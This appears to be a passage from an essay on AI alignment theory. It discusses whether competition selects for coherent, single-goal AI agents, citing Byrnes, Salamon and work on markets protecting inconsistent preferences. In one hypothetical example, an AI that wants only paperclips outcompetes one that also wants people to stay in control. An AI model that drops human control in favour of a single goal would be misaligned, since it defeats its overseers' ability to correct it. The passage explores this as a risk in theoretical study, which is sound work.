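Byrnes argues that competition could make AI systems coherent, because, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents that also care about something else. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants people to stay in control. Salamon replies that even a single-minded agent may do best by creating agents that care about more than its goal. An agent that wanted to map one branch of mathematics might get more done with researchers who loved mathematics in general, because it wouldn't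 have to supervise them as closely.

Competition may also harm inconsistent agents less than the replicator story suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected-utility theory, and Sven von Widekind on how such preferences can be stable under evolution. A shop that tried to money-pump its customers would have to compete with shops that didn't. An AI system that could deal with only one trader would lack this protection and would have to rely on its own consistency or on that trader's goodwill.
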